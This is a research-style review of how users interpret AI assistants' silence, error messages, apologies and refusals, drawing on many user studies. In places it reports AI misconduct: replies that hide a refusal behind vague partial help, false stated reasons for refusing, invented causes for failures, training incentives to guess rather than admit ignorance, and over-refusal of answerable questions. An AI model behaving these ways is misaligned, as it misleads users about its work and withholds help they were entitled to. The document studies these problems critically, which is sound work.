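How worried a user should be depends on how long the assistant normally takes. Suppose, as an illustration, that 2% of requests fail without any message, and that 5% of healthy requests take more than 30 seconds. Out of 1,000 requests, 20 fail and 980 are healthy. At 30 seconds, all 20 failed requests are silent, and so are 49 of the healthy ones (5% of 980). The chance that a silent request has failed is therefore

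20 ÷ (20 + 49) = 29%.

Now suppose the assistant handles longer tasks, and half of its healthy requests take more than 30 seconds. There are now 490 healthy requests still running, so the chance of failure is

20 ÷ (20 + 490) = 4%.

More generally, if a share *f* of requests fail silently and a share *s* of the rest are still running, the chance that a silent request has failed is *f* ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*) × *s*). This chance depends on the failure rate as well as the normal wait, as a third invented case shows.

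| Situation | Failed requests per 1,000 | Healthy requests still running at 30 seconds | Chance that a silent request has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most replies are quick | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| Long replies are common | 20 | 490 | 4% |
| Most replies are quick, but there is an outage | 300 | 35 | 90% |

In the first two cases, the chance of failure was 2% before the wait began. Thirty seconds of silence raises it to more than 28% when replies are usually quick, but only to about 4% when long replies are common. Users need to know the normal wait to infer much from silence, so someone who has no idea whether a task takes seconds or an hour learns almost nothing from half a minute.

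Regular users may learn how long a wait is normal, but this is harder when the same assistant answers some questions at once and works on others for many minutes. Whether to resend a request also depends on what happens if it runs twice. Resending a trivia question does little harm even when the first request is probably still running, while repeating a payment could be expensive even if the first request were much more likely to have failed.

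### Outages and disappearances

Users can't easily tell when an outage has raised the failure rate. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of knowledge workers going without language models, mentions a major outage in November 2025 at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. The outage disrupted ChatGPT and other services worldwide. Users who blamed their own connection or OpenAI's models would have been wrong. Even the usual check of opening another website could have misled them, because other sites were failing too.

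The studies that look most closely at how users explain a loss of service concern AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) examined discussions among users in China whose companions changed or vanished while new national rules were coming in. Users compared the text of the rules, the platforms' statements, and what had happened to different accounts and services. Some blamed the rules or pressure to comply with them, others suspected commercial motives, and some thought both had played a part. They never agreed on an explanation, even though together they had much more evidence than a single user whose assistant doesn't respond.

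The explanation people settle on affects what they do next. In *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026), users went through similar events, such as a new model version or stricter safeguards, but those who thought the loss was reversible kept trying to fix it, while those who thought it was permanent looked back on the relationship and began to accept its end. Users also tended to see their AI companion as separate from the company running it, so they could blame the company without blaming the companion. People who use an assistant for spreadsheets probably have less reason to make that distinction, and could switch to another product.

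### When silence means that all is well

Silence means the opposite when a system's job is to warn people. Research on alarms, much of it by Joachim Meyer, separates compliance from reliance. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency not to act while there is no alert. A driver who brakes when a collision warning sounds is complying, and one who stops checking the road because no warning has sounded is relying. Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly, to cover both.

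In principle, false alarms should weaken compliance because they make alerts less believable, while misses, when the system fails to report a real problem, should weaken reliance because they make silence less believable.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge for values outside a safe range. The gauge went out of range in half of the 80 trials. One group had no help, one had a perfect automated aid that spoke when the gauge went out of range, and two had aids that made 32 errors each. The researchers told the last two groups which kind of error to expect.

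| | Aid that gave false alarms | Aid that missed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms that were correct | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 |
| Silent trials with no failure | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 |
| Average time to respond to a real failure after an alarm | 1.69 seconds | 0.37 seconds |
| How often participants went along with the aid's errors | 35% | 5% |

As expected, participants whose aid missed failures checked the gauge more and followed the target less well than those with the perfect aid, but they still responded to alarms at once. Participants whose aid gave false alarms responded to alarms slowly, and they also kept checking the gauge when the aid was silent, even though its silence was never wrong.

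Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the whole system as unreliable. They also suggest that the alarms may have been distracting, since the aid prone to false alarms gave alerts in 72 trials and the other in only 8. Each group had about eight people and the aids were wrong 40% of the time, so the experiment is better evidence that false alarms can weaken trust in silence than of how large the effect would be in a real product. Still, users of an assistant that sends many needless warnings may check everything even when it is silent.

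The opposite danger is that people don't check at all. Automation bias is the tendency to let a system's output replace one's own checks. When people fail to act on a problem because the system gave no warning, researchers who study this bias call it an omission error. The crew of the Royal Majesty made this error. Dixon's participants mostly avoided it, and overlooked only 5% of the failures the aid missed. But they knew that the aid missed failures, the screen flashed red after every wrong response, and every second trial contained a failure. Most people using an AI assistant have none of these reminders.

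Suppose that 2% of flights change and that the agent watching for changes to a flight never raises a false alarm. If it catches 95% of the changes, silence reduces the chance of an unnoticed change from 2% to about 0.1%. If it catches only 20%, like the second aid in Dixon's experiment, the chance falls only to 1.6%, so the user should check almost as often as someone with no agent. If the agent has crashed, the user learns nothing from its silence. The user sees the same empty inbox in all three cases. Silent failures in Wu's personal assistant lasted as long as 60 days, which suggests that a failure can go unnoticed for some time.

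### Vanished answers and changed models

An assistant can also take back an answer, or change how it produces one, without saying so. A chat service may show the start of a reply and then remove it because the connection failed or a filter blocked the rest. Without an explanation, a user who has read the first few lines can't tell which happened, and may reasonably suspect that someone didn't want them to see the rest.

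A change of model is harder to notice because the user still gets a fluent reply. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began to choose automatically between a faster model and one that reasons for longer. The next day, chief executive Sam Altman said that the switching system had failed for part of launch day, which had made GPT-5 seem much less capable. Users had seen only worse answers and had no way to know that a fault had caused them. Many also objected to the removal of older models from the menu, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, also sends some requests to a weaker model.

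Companies differ in how much warning they give of such changes. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) proposes a way to rate the risks of changes to AI companions. It contrasts Soulmate, which announced its closure about a week ahead, with Replika, which removed erotic role-play without notice. The paper distinguishes notice from later acknowledgement, which comes too late for users to prepare. If users learn of a model change only afterwards, they may already have acted on a weaker answer or decided that the assistant is bad at a task it normally does well.

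In September 2025, people noticed that ChatGPT was passing some sensitive or emotional messages to a different model from the one they had chosen, and many complained. Nick Turley, who led ChatGPT, replied that the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. That helps people who already suspect a switch, but others are more likely to think their question was the problem and spend time rewording it.

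## How do people read error messages, and what do they do next?

After an error message, a user needs to know whose fault the failure was, whether the problem will pass, whether anything has changed, and what to try next.

Attribution theory is a psychological account of how people explain events. In Bernard Weiner's 1985 version, people look for the cause of a bad outcome, then judge who or what was responsible and whether it is likely to happen again. Candrian and Scherer (2023) apply this to computers in *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures*. If the cause of a failure seems lasting, people expect more failures and lose more trust than if it seems temporary.

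The state of an unfinished task matters a great deal once agents can spend money, but attribution theory is of little help in understanding it. After a failed rebooking, for example, the traveller may hold the old ticket, the new one, both or neither. The examples below describe one such failure at three levels of detail.

| Message | Whose fault? | Will it pass? | Has anything changed? | What to try? |
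|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Something went wrong." | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| "The airline's booking system stopped responding." | The airline's system | Open | Open | Open |
| "The airline's booking system went down for maintenance before I could change your ticket. You still fly on Thursday and have paid nothing. The system should be back at 3 p.m., so ask me again then." | The airline's system | Yes, at about 3 p.m. | No | Ask again after 3 p.m. |

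The middle message mostly helps the traveller decide whom to blame, and doesn't show whether it is safe to retry. The longest message answers all four questions, if it is true. Sometimes an agent can't determine whether the airline made the change before the connection dropped, but it can still say so and ask the traveller to check the booking before trying again.

### Whose fault is it, and will it happen again?

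Many early users of voice assistants blamed themselves when a request failed, although people tend to blame something else for their failures. Luger and Sellen (2016), in *Like Having a Really bad PA*, interviewed 14 regular users of Siri, Google Now or Cortana. Those who considered themselves technically knowledgeable tended to blame the technology, while the others were more likely to blame themselves. One said, "I wasn't using the right words." Another called a mistake "all my fault" and felt "really stupid".

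The less technical users also tended to think the assistant couldn't learn, so they experimented less after a failure. In Weiner's terms, they blamed themselves and assumed the problem was permanent. The technical users were more forgiving because they knew speech recognition was hard, and they kept trying other commands until something worked.

Some of the self-blame was probably misplaced. Four of the five women said their assistant could not reliably recognise their voice, a problem the men reported less consistently. Participants responded to failures by speaking more slowly, dropping words and changing their accents. The interviews relied on 14 volunteers who recalled their experiences in 2014 and 2015 and rated their own technical knowledge, so they are better evidence that self-blame happens than of how common it is.

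*Resilient Chatbots* (Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues, 2019) reports that Porcheron's team thought people struggled to fix failed requests to Alexa partly because its error messages did not indicate what had gone wrong.

Expertise still seems to affect how people explain strange behaviour, though novices may no longer blame themselves. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Rapp and colleagues on nonsensical replies from ChatGPT. People with a computing background and heavy users of language models saw such a reply as an error and carried on, while novices saw the model as acting on its own and found it uncanny.

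What people have heard about a system can also affect whether they expect a fault to last. In their third study, Candrian and Scherer had 561 people forecast stock prices with help from a system that made one conspicuous mistake. Some read that the system was a self-learning "AI", others that it was rule-based and "algorithmic". Right after the mistake, trust averaged 64.7 for the "AI" and 60.2 for the "algorithm". Half of each group also received a short explanation of why the mistake had happened.

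The explanation made no difference to trust at first. Over the following rounds, trust in the "algorithm" rose by about 0.9 points a round without an explanation and 1.7 with one, while trust in the "AI" recovered at about the same rate either way. Candrian and Scherer think people expect a rule-based system to repeat its mistakes unless they hear otherwise, but expect an AI system to learn. The difference in the explanation's effect between the two systems was only just statistically significant (p = .044). If they are right, users may trust an assistant again too soon after a mistake, because it doesn't necessarily learn from mistakes in one person's chat.

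### What do users try?

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest record of what people do when a chat goes badly. It analyses 249,834 conversations, sampled at random from two weeks of consumer use of Anthropic's Claude.ai in April and May 2026. The sample excludes agents such as Claude Code.

Shao and colleagues looked for friction, defined as any event in a conversation that "impedes or slows a user's progress toward their goal". This includes wrong answers, misunderstandings, vague requests and rounds of clarification, as well as technical failures. They don't give separate figures for error messages, so the results show how people respond to friction in general.

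To protect privacy, the researchers never read the conversations. Anthropic's analysis tool, Clio, used a language model to assess whether each conversation contained friction, where the friction came from, what the user did next and whether the episode was productive. An episode counted as productive if it led to clarification, refinement or learning. Clio then grouped similar descriptions, and the researchers sorted the groups of user responses into types by hand.

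About half the conversations (49.7%) contained friction. The model attributed 19.4% of these cases to the user, usually because the request was underspecified, and 38.6% to the assistant. In the remaining 42.0%, problems on both sides compounded each other, as when the assistant misread a vague request. Users actively tried to recover in 78.7% of the conversations with friction.

| What the user did | Share of conversations with friction |
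|---|---|
| Corrected the model or supplied what it lacked | 49.7% |
| Reworded or repeated the request | 22.3% |
| Restarted within the same chat | 0.8% |

In the top row, which happens to match the overall rate of friction, Shao and colleagues count both corrections and cases where people pasted in text because the assistant couldn't open a link. The figure in the bottom row is probably too low, because the analysis could not track people who left and opened a new chat, as they naturally might after an error message.

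Some steps worked much better than others. Episodes were productive 81.5% of the time when users challenged the model's reasoning, 80.3% when they asked for a simpler output, 76.8% when they corrected a factual error and 67.1% for clarifying questions and similar checks. Rewording worked less well. The outcome was unproductive in 19.8% of cases where users changed only the language of a request, and in 40.4% where they reworded it after an image was removed.

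This doesn't show that users should challenge the model more often, because someone who can point to a flaw in the reasoning already knows what is wrong and may have succeeded for that reason. A productive episode could also end in a wrong answer. The labels are uncertain too. The researchers first checked them on ten public conversations for each question, where the model's labels matched people's 56% of the time, then revised the instructions until they matched every time. Because the instructions were tuned on those examples, the perfect match is only weak evidence that the labels are accurate for the other quarter of a million.

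Still, the pattern suggests that vague errors are so hard to recover from because the most successful responses all depend on having something specific to respond to. "Something went wrong" contains no reasoning to challenge and no fact to correct, so users can only repeat the request, reword it or start again.

Rewording prompts may also wear people out. Ammari and colleagues studied 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates exchanged with ChatGPT between December 2022 and January 2024. Students who revised their prompts more, or expressed more frustration, were more likely to stop using it. The study can't show that the effort drove them away, because it had few students and no random assignment, and people with harder problems would also revise more.

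### What can the assistant offer?

Ashktorab and colleagues asked how people prefer a chatbot to respond when it misunderstands them. In one scenario, a customer wants to add a daughter to a credit card account, and the chatbot thinks the customer wants to add a credit card. The researchers wrote eight responses. The chatbot could act on its best guess, ask the customer to repeat the request, ask whether its guess was right, offer a list of options or pass the customer to a person. The other three responses explained the misunderstanding by pointing out words the chatbot had or hadn't understood.

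The 203 participants read pairs of these conversations and chose the one they preferred, making 1,624 choices in all. They preferred the list of options to every other response, and an explanation of which words the chatbot didn't know came second. Acting on a guess was generally unpopular, and some participants found it rude. The human agent came last among the responses when the customer's second attempt succeeded, but second when it failed.

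A list of options shows people what they can try without explaining what went wrong, so its popularity suggests that people care more about what to do next than about the cause. But the experiment measured preferences among scripted conversations. The customer's second attempt was the same whatever the chatbot did, so the experiment could not show which response was best at fixing the problem. The researchers also excluded 137 of the 340 participants for failing attention checks. The scripts imitated an older kind of chatbot that can easily offer a menu because it matches each request to a fixed list of tasks.

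Ashktorab and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred a robot to carry on until they corrected it, and liked it less when it acknowledged a mistake. Carrying on may be tolerable when a robot fetches the wrong cup, but an agent that goes ahead with a payment it is unsure about could do damage before anyone corrects it.

Advice also has to be usable by the person who receives it. Sato (2026), in *Repair as Representational Work*, examined 18 public accounts by people who had built software with AI. One of them received two suggestions from the same reviewer, carried out the one that could be restated as an instruction, and abandoned the one that required judgement. Another rebuilt a project three times because she couldn't read the code well enough to see what had broken. Sato presents this as a possible pattern that needs further study, since it comes from a few people's recollections.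 It could plausibly apply to error messages too. Most travellers would get further with "Sign in to your airline account again" than with "Authentication token expired", even though the latter is an exact diagnosis.

### Does an apology restore deserved trust?

Many error messages include an apology, and people prefer some kinds to others. In a 2022 experiment by Mahmood and colleagues, people shopped online with a simulated smart speaker that made mistakes. *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023) reports that participants preferred a serious apology that accepted blame to one that wasn't serious, didn't accept blame, or both. The 2023 study used this kind of apology: the assistant admitted that it had confused two items and explained that several items matched the same keyword.

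Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, tested whether an apology also repairs trust. Participants watched videos of a house search in which a small drone scouted ahead and advised them. At one point the drone reported that the way was clear, but they ran into a thief or a smoking bomb. The drone then told half of the participants that its camera signal or object detection had been faulty, and added, "I am sorry this put you in danger." It said nothing to the rest.

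Among 64 civilians, trust rose afterwards by 0.80 points on a six-point scale with the apology and by 0.34 points without it. Among 65 soldiers, the apology made no significant difference. Some soldiers explained that people in the military say "I was wrong" but rarely "I am sorry". The two groups took part in separate studies, and the soldiers were all men, so this only suggests a cultural difference.

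The timing of the last trust rating makes the civilian result harder to see as good news. Participants gave the rating after the drone's next piece of advice but before they could find out whether that advice was right, so the extra trust came from the apology alone, not from better performance. A faulty camera seems to be a reason to trust the same drone less on the next floor, unless somebody has fixed it. Kox and colleagues warn that trust based on humanlike behaviour may be misplaced.

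An apology can justify renewed trust if it includes information relevant to the next task. "I read the date in the American format, and I've now switched to the European one" gives users a reason to expect fewer mistakes and something to check. "I'm so sorry, you're absolutely right" gives them neither, and a language model can produce it just as easily when it is about to repeat the mistake. If reliable and unreliable assistants apologize in the same words, the apology doesn't help users judge how much to trust each one, just as a uniform delay doesn't.

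Ammari and colleagues found that apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest predictor that a student would return the following week, ahead of every kind of completed task. They suggest that people find it rewarding when a system acknowledges and repairs a failure. But in the exchanges they describe, the student points out a mistake and gets both an apology and a correction. The correction may have brought the student back, or the students who received apologies may simply have been the ones committed enough to complain. Returning also measures goodwill rather than well-placed trust, because people can keep using a tool that they trust too much.

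Goodwill still has some value, because a person who abandons a mostly reliable assistant after one mistake is underrelying on it. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, a study of online health consultations, argues that repairing trust is harder than building it because people who feel let down have negative emotions and fear further harm. An apology may help with the emotions, while an explanation is more likely to help with the next task. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (Hill, Owen and Hough, 2026) summarises research on robots by Kim and colleagues (2026), in which emotional responses to an error increased trust and reduced frustration, and explanations improved people's understanding and their confidence about future tasks. Explanations alone could seem cold, and combining the two worked best. Zhu and colleagues likewise recommend that agents explain a mistake as well as acknowledge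 it.

### What if the message names the wrong cause?

A specific message is more useful than a vague one only if it is right often enough. A user who sees "Check your internet connection" while the assistant's own servers are down may restart a working router, perhaps several times.

Suppose a failure has two equally likely causes, and the fix for each takes five minutes to try. After a vague message, users pick the right fix first half the time, so they need 7.5 minutes on average. Now suppose the message names a cause and is right 80% of the time. The average then depends on how long users keep trying the named fix when it doesn't work.

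| Message | What users do | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | Try one fix, then the other | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5 minutes |
| Names a cause, right 80% of the time | Try the named fix once, then the other | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 minutes |
| Names a cause, right 80% of the time | Try the named fix three times, then the other | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 minutes |

An error message that is usually right can delay people more than one with no diagnosis, if they believe it too firmly. Inconsistent messages also make it harder to learn what to do. Zhu and colleagues note that people can adapt to errors that follow a pattern but not to random ones. If an expired login appears as a network problem on Monday and a missing permission on Tuesday, the user can't learn that signing in again would fix both.

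An error message that gives the wrong cause can also lead users to believe in a limit that doesn't exist. Suppose an agent replies "I can't read your calendar" when the calendar service is only down for ten minutes. The user may reasonably conclude that the agent can't read calendars at all and never ask again. Language models make this more likely because they can give a plausible reason for a failure even when they have no information about its cause.

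People quickly form expectations of what an assistant can do. Most of the people Luger and Sellen interviewed had settled theirs after an assistant failed at an important task between two and six times. One gave it "the benefit of the doubt" at first, then decided it was "always going to be rubbish". Another gave up asking Siri to book cinema tickets after several attempts. Many kept using their assistants, but only for simple jobs such as reminders.

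A user's mistaken belief that an assistant can't do something can last much longer than a mistaken belief that a fix works. Someone who keeps restarting a router will eventually suspect that the router isn't the problem, but someone who has stopped asking the assistant about their calendar will never see the request succeed.

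## How do users judge an assistant that says it cannot answer?

An assistant that says "I can't" during a temporary fault misleads its user. Often, though, it really can't answer or isn't allowed to, and the user still has to work out why. If someone asks how much of a medicine to give their dog and the assistant replies, "I'm unable to answer that question," it could have three different reasons.

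| Reason | What it could mean here | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | The assistant found no reliable dose for dogs | Paste in the leaflet that came with the medicine |
| Lack of a capability or permission | The assistant can't open the vet's records, which give the dog's weight | Type in the weight, or grant access |
| Policy | The company doesn't allow advice on doses | Ask the vet, since more information won't change the reply |

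*Broadening the scope of noncompliance*, from the research institute Ai2, recommends different replies for different requests, from a direct refusal to an admission that the model lacks the ability. *Cannot or Should Not?*, a workshop paper on refusals in training data, argues that existing classifications of refusals often cover what a model should not do but leave out what it cannot do.

When an assistant uses the same wording whatever its reason for not answering, users can only guess the reason from their own question. That is enough if they asked how to hack a computer, but several reasons are plausible if they asked about a dog's medicine. The main experiments on refusals measured how people felt about them, so there is no direct evidence on how often people guess the reason correctly.

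A stated reason may not help either, because it can be wrong. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), researchers asked models to repeat Wikipedia text on social issues. GPT-4.1 in particular often declined on the grounds that the text was too long, and sometimes added that repeating it was impractical. The researchers treat such explanations as language that models have learned to use when refusing, and call some of them dubious. A user who believed the text was too long might split it into smaller pieces, which wouldn't help if the topic was the real obstacle.

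### Correct answers, false answers and refusals

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared people's reactions to refusals, correct answers and false answers within one session. Their 599 US participants each saw 18 everyday questions, such as whether tap water is safe to drink. The replies appeared gradually, as if a model were typing them, but the researchers had prepared them in advance with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. To make the false answers, they had the models change an important fact in a correct answer while keeping the answer believable.

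One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two, and two groups saw four. The other replies were always half correct and half false. Some groups saw only a statement that the AI could not answer. Others also saw a reason, either that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with every reply and the accuracy of every answer, both out of 5.

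| Refusals among 18 replies | Satisfaction: correct | Satisfaction: false | Satisfaction: refusal | Accuracy: correct | Accuracy: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.98 | 3.06 |
| 2, unexplained | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.86 | 3.06 |
| 2, explained | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.89 | 3.05 |
| 4, unexplained | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 3.92 | 3.11 |
| 4, explained | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 3.91 | 3.16 |

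Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, then with refusals. They rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones, so they weren't completely fooled. But they still rated the false answers about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy, so many probably thought a false answer had a fair chance of being right.

Explanations raised satisfaction with rare refusals from 1.23 to 1.91, still more than a point below satisfaction with the false answers. For frequent refusals, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. The effect was reliably larger for rare refusals (p = .001), and Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations can't make up for refusing too often. The explanations may also have started to sound automatic, because the researchers used only two stock reasons and people who saw four explained refusals read each reason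 twice.

It made no difference which of the two reasons participants saw. The researchers had assigned both, and neither described a real search, so a made-up reason can evidently satisfy people. Similarly, a false explanation raised trust in the chatbot that replied instantly in Zhang's videos.

The experiment may exaggerate how much people dislike refusals in practice. Participants hadn't chosen the questions, couldn't ask a follow-up, and lost nothing by believing a false answer. An assistant that won't say what happens if you swallow gum also looks more incompetent than careful. Participants disliked the refusals they got, but when asked at the end about refusals in general, they mostly agreed that it is more ethical for an AI system to refuse than to risk giving false information (4.12 out of 5).

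### Does refusing make the other answers more credible?

If an assistant declines questions when it is unsure, the answers it does give should deserve more trust. Suppose it gets 76 of 80 easy questions right and would guess 8 of 20 hard ones correctly. Its answers are 84% accurate if it answers all 100 questions and 95% accurate if it declines the hard ones.

Nahar's participants rated correct answers about equally accurate whether or not the assistant sometimes refused to answer, and the same was true of false answers. They also thought all the assistants were about equally confident in the answers they gave. They saw a refusal as a sign of low confidence about that particular question, but apparently didn't conclude that the assistant was being careful about the questions it did answer.

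Participants in this experiment were right not to treat the refusals as a reason to trust the remaining answers more. The researchers rotated the refusals across questions, so the assistant was no more likely to refuse where it would otherwise have been wrong, and half the answers were false in every group. The result is good evidence that people don't automatically read refusal as a sign of care, but it doesn't show whether they would learn to do so with an assistant that declined the questions it was likely to get wrong.

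Users might need to know the rule an assistant uses to decide when not to answer. Nahar and colleagues suggest that specialised systems with a fixed confidence threshold could tell users about it. For example, if an assistant told a dog's owner "I give a dose only when two veterinary sources agree", the owner would have a reason to trust the doses it does give, provided it follows the rule.

### People who want a definite answer

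People differ in their need for cognitive closure, psychologists' term for the desire for definite answers and the dislike of ambiguity. Nahar and colleagues measured this need by asking participants how well six statements described them, including "I don't like situations that are uncertain."

People were almost 2 points less satisfied with refusals than with answers, whatever their need for closure. The researchers had expected people with a high need for closure to be especially dissatisfied with refusals.

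Need for closure did affect how well people told correct answers from false ones. People with a low need (one standard deviation below average) rated correct answers 0.93 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.72 points for people with a high need. People with a high need also rated the assistant that never refused 0.41 points higher overall than the ones that did, a preference that people with a low need didn't reliably share. So the people who most preferred an assistant that always answers were also somewhat worse at noticing false answers, which is a reason not to adjust how readily an assistant guesses to suit each user's taste.

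### Explaining, redirecting and helping in part

The wording of a refusal can make it less annoying. In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared brief, factual, diverting and opinionated refusals in two studies, one on refusals due to technical limits and the other on refusals due to policy. Participants found the brief refusals, which gave no reason, the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

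In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) added a style they call partial compliance, in which the assistant gives general information but no details the user could act on. Each of 480 US participants rated eight prepared replies on 7-point scales. Participants played a role with either a harmless or a harmful motive. For example, they might want classic jokes for a light-hearted coffee-table book, or jokes to use against a particular group.

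Participants liked full help best, even when their assigned motive was harmful. Among the refusals, they liked partial compliance most and flat refusals least, with refusals that gave a reason or offered a related topic in between. Compared with full help, partial compliance lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction, transparency and willingness to use the assistant again by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The assigned motive had little effect on the ratings, though some participants may not have kept to their roles.

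Partial compliance can hide a refusal. Zheng and colleagues define it as a deliberately vague or incomplete reply that doesn't say the assistant is refusing. A dog owner who asks for a dose and gets a paragraph on how vets calculate doses may think the assistant doesn't have the figure, when it has withheld it. People rated such replies as more transparent than flat refusals, which suggests that a transparency rating doesn't show whether they realise the assistant refused. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* describes similar replies from newer models such as GPT-5, which seem to go along with a request but don't fulfil it.

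An assistant could instead say, "I can explain how vets work out a dose, but I'm not allowed to give you a figure." The style closest to this in the experiment, which declines openly and offers something related, scored lower than partial compliance. Partial compliance may therefore have scored higher partly because people didn't notice the refusal.

### Refusals on ethical grounds

People seem to mind a refusal more when the assistant objects to the request than when it cannot help. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed almost 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' replies to the same prompt and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Ordinary replies won 36% of their comparisons, refusals on technical grounds won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. When compared with an ordinary reply, technical refusals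 won 13% of comparisons and ethical refusals won 4%.

Pasch suggests that ethical refusals can sound moralising, as if the system were judging the user, while people accept technical limits as facts about the software. This is plausible, but the two kinds of refusal also follow different kinds of request. Someone who asks for today's gold price may half expect a model without internet access to decline, while someone who asks for an edgy joke may not expect a refusal. Voters judged ethical refusals less harshly when the prompt was clearly sensitive, and when the refusal was detailed and closely tied to the prompt.

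Chatbot Arena may also make refusals look worse than they do in ordinary use. Voters often see another model answer the question that the first one declined, which makes the refusal look unnecessary. Someone who uses a single assistant doesn't have that comparison.

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw on research into how people refuse each other to offer an explanation of why the stated reason matters. If the assistant says it lacks the ability, the responsibility is its own. If it cites its rules, the responsibility lies with whoever wrote them. If it calls the request harmful or wrong, it blames the person who asked. The same company policy could be the reason for either of the last two replies.

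Li and colleagues gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and found that most models tended to justify their refusals on ethical grounds. The researchers didn't test how users reacted. An ethical objection may be fair when someone asks for help with a crime, but a person who asks about self-harm could hear the same objection as a rebuke and stop looking for help.

### Do people leave after a refusal?

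The studies so far recorded ratings and votes. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used records of real conversations with 15 models to look at whether people kept talking to the assistant. People who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the reply, so simply comparing refused prompts with answered ones would be misleading. Kireyev therefore used the randomness in how models generate text, which leads the same model to refuse a prompt sometimes and answer it at other times. Comparing what users did after refusals and after answers to near-identical prompts gives an estimate of the refusal's own effect.

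Kireyev made 13 estimates precise enough to interpret, each for one model in one set of conversations. In seven, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The estimates hold only if nothing else about the prompts explains both the refusal and the user's departure, and they cover only prompts that a moderation tool had rated at least slightly risky. The users were also more likely than most to be enthusiasts and testers.

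People who continue a conversation after a refusal aren't necessarily satisfied. In one set of conversations with GPT-3.5, 41% of the messages users sent after a refusal were empty, and 78% of the rest repeated or escalated the request. The empty messages made the model try again, and it often produced the content it had just refused. Users who discover this have good reason to think "I can't" applies only to that attempt.

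| Study | Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues | Satisfaction with each reply | Whether the refusal was the better choice |
| Wester and colleagues | Ratings of frustration, usefulness, appropriateness and relevance | What people do next |
| Zheng and colleagues | Ratings by people playing a role | Whether people realise that the assistant refused |
| Pasch | Votes between two replies | How a refusal looks with no rival answer beside it |
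| Kireyev | Whether the user sends another message | Whether the user stays out of satisfaction or persistence |

All five studies suggest that refusals have drawbacks, but they measure different ones. A refusal can annoy a person and lead them to vote against it, yet still leave them better off than a false answer would. Leaving the chat is also ambiguous, since the dog's owner may close it to ring the vet.

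### What if training rewards satisfaction?

Developers train many models partly on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate replies, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of reply they favour. Nahar and colleagues warn that this training could teach a model to guess.

Their figures show how strong the incentive could be. Suppose that training rewarded a model according to their participants' average satisfaction, and that the model's guess had a probability *p* of being right. The expected reward for guessing would be roughly

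3.8*p* + 3.0(1 − *p*).

Even a guess that was certain to be wrong would score 3.0, while the best-liked kind of refusal would score 1.9. Asking people to rate accuracy instead would help only a little, because they rated the accuracy of false answers at about 3.1 out of 5.

Developers can avoid this by checking the answers and penalising errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0 and a false answer −3. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, or 4*p* − 3, so it beats refusing only when *p* is above 75%. A larger penalty would make the model more cautious, but a model can become too cautious. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of false answers when it answered, but refused 57% of the questions it could have answered.

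Reward models, which score replies and can guide training, don't always rank refusals the way users do. Zheng and colleagues tested six and found that they often ranked partial compliance lowest among the refusals, although people liked it best. Several ranked flat refusals first when the user's motive was harmful. Developers can therefore end up rewarding refusals that users dislike. The experiment concerned safety, so it doesn't show how reward models score an admission of ignorance.

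The obvious reply to the warning is that user satisfaction is the wrong goal. Zheng's participants were happiest when the assistant helped with harmful requests, but nobody would train it to do so for that reason. Nahar and colleagues likewise argue that user dissatisfaction alone doesn't justify relaxing a refusal policy, especially in medicine or law, where a false answer can do far more harm than an unwelcome refusal.

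People might also judge refusals differently over months of use. Nahar's participants spent about 17 minutes on the study and didn't learn during it which answers were false. A dog owner who acts on a wrong dose may discover the error, and may then value an assistant that admits ignorance. But many errors go unnoticed, and repeated refusals can wear people down. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a paper on mental health support, treats a refusal as an experience that develops over a conversation, which a rating of one reply can't capture.

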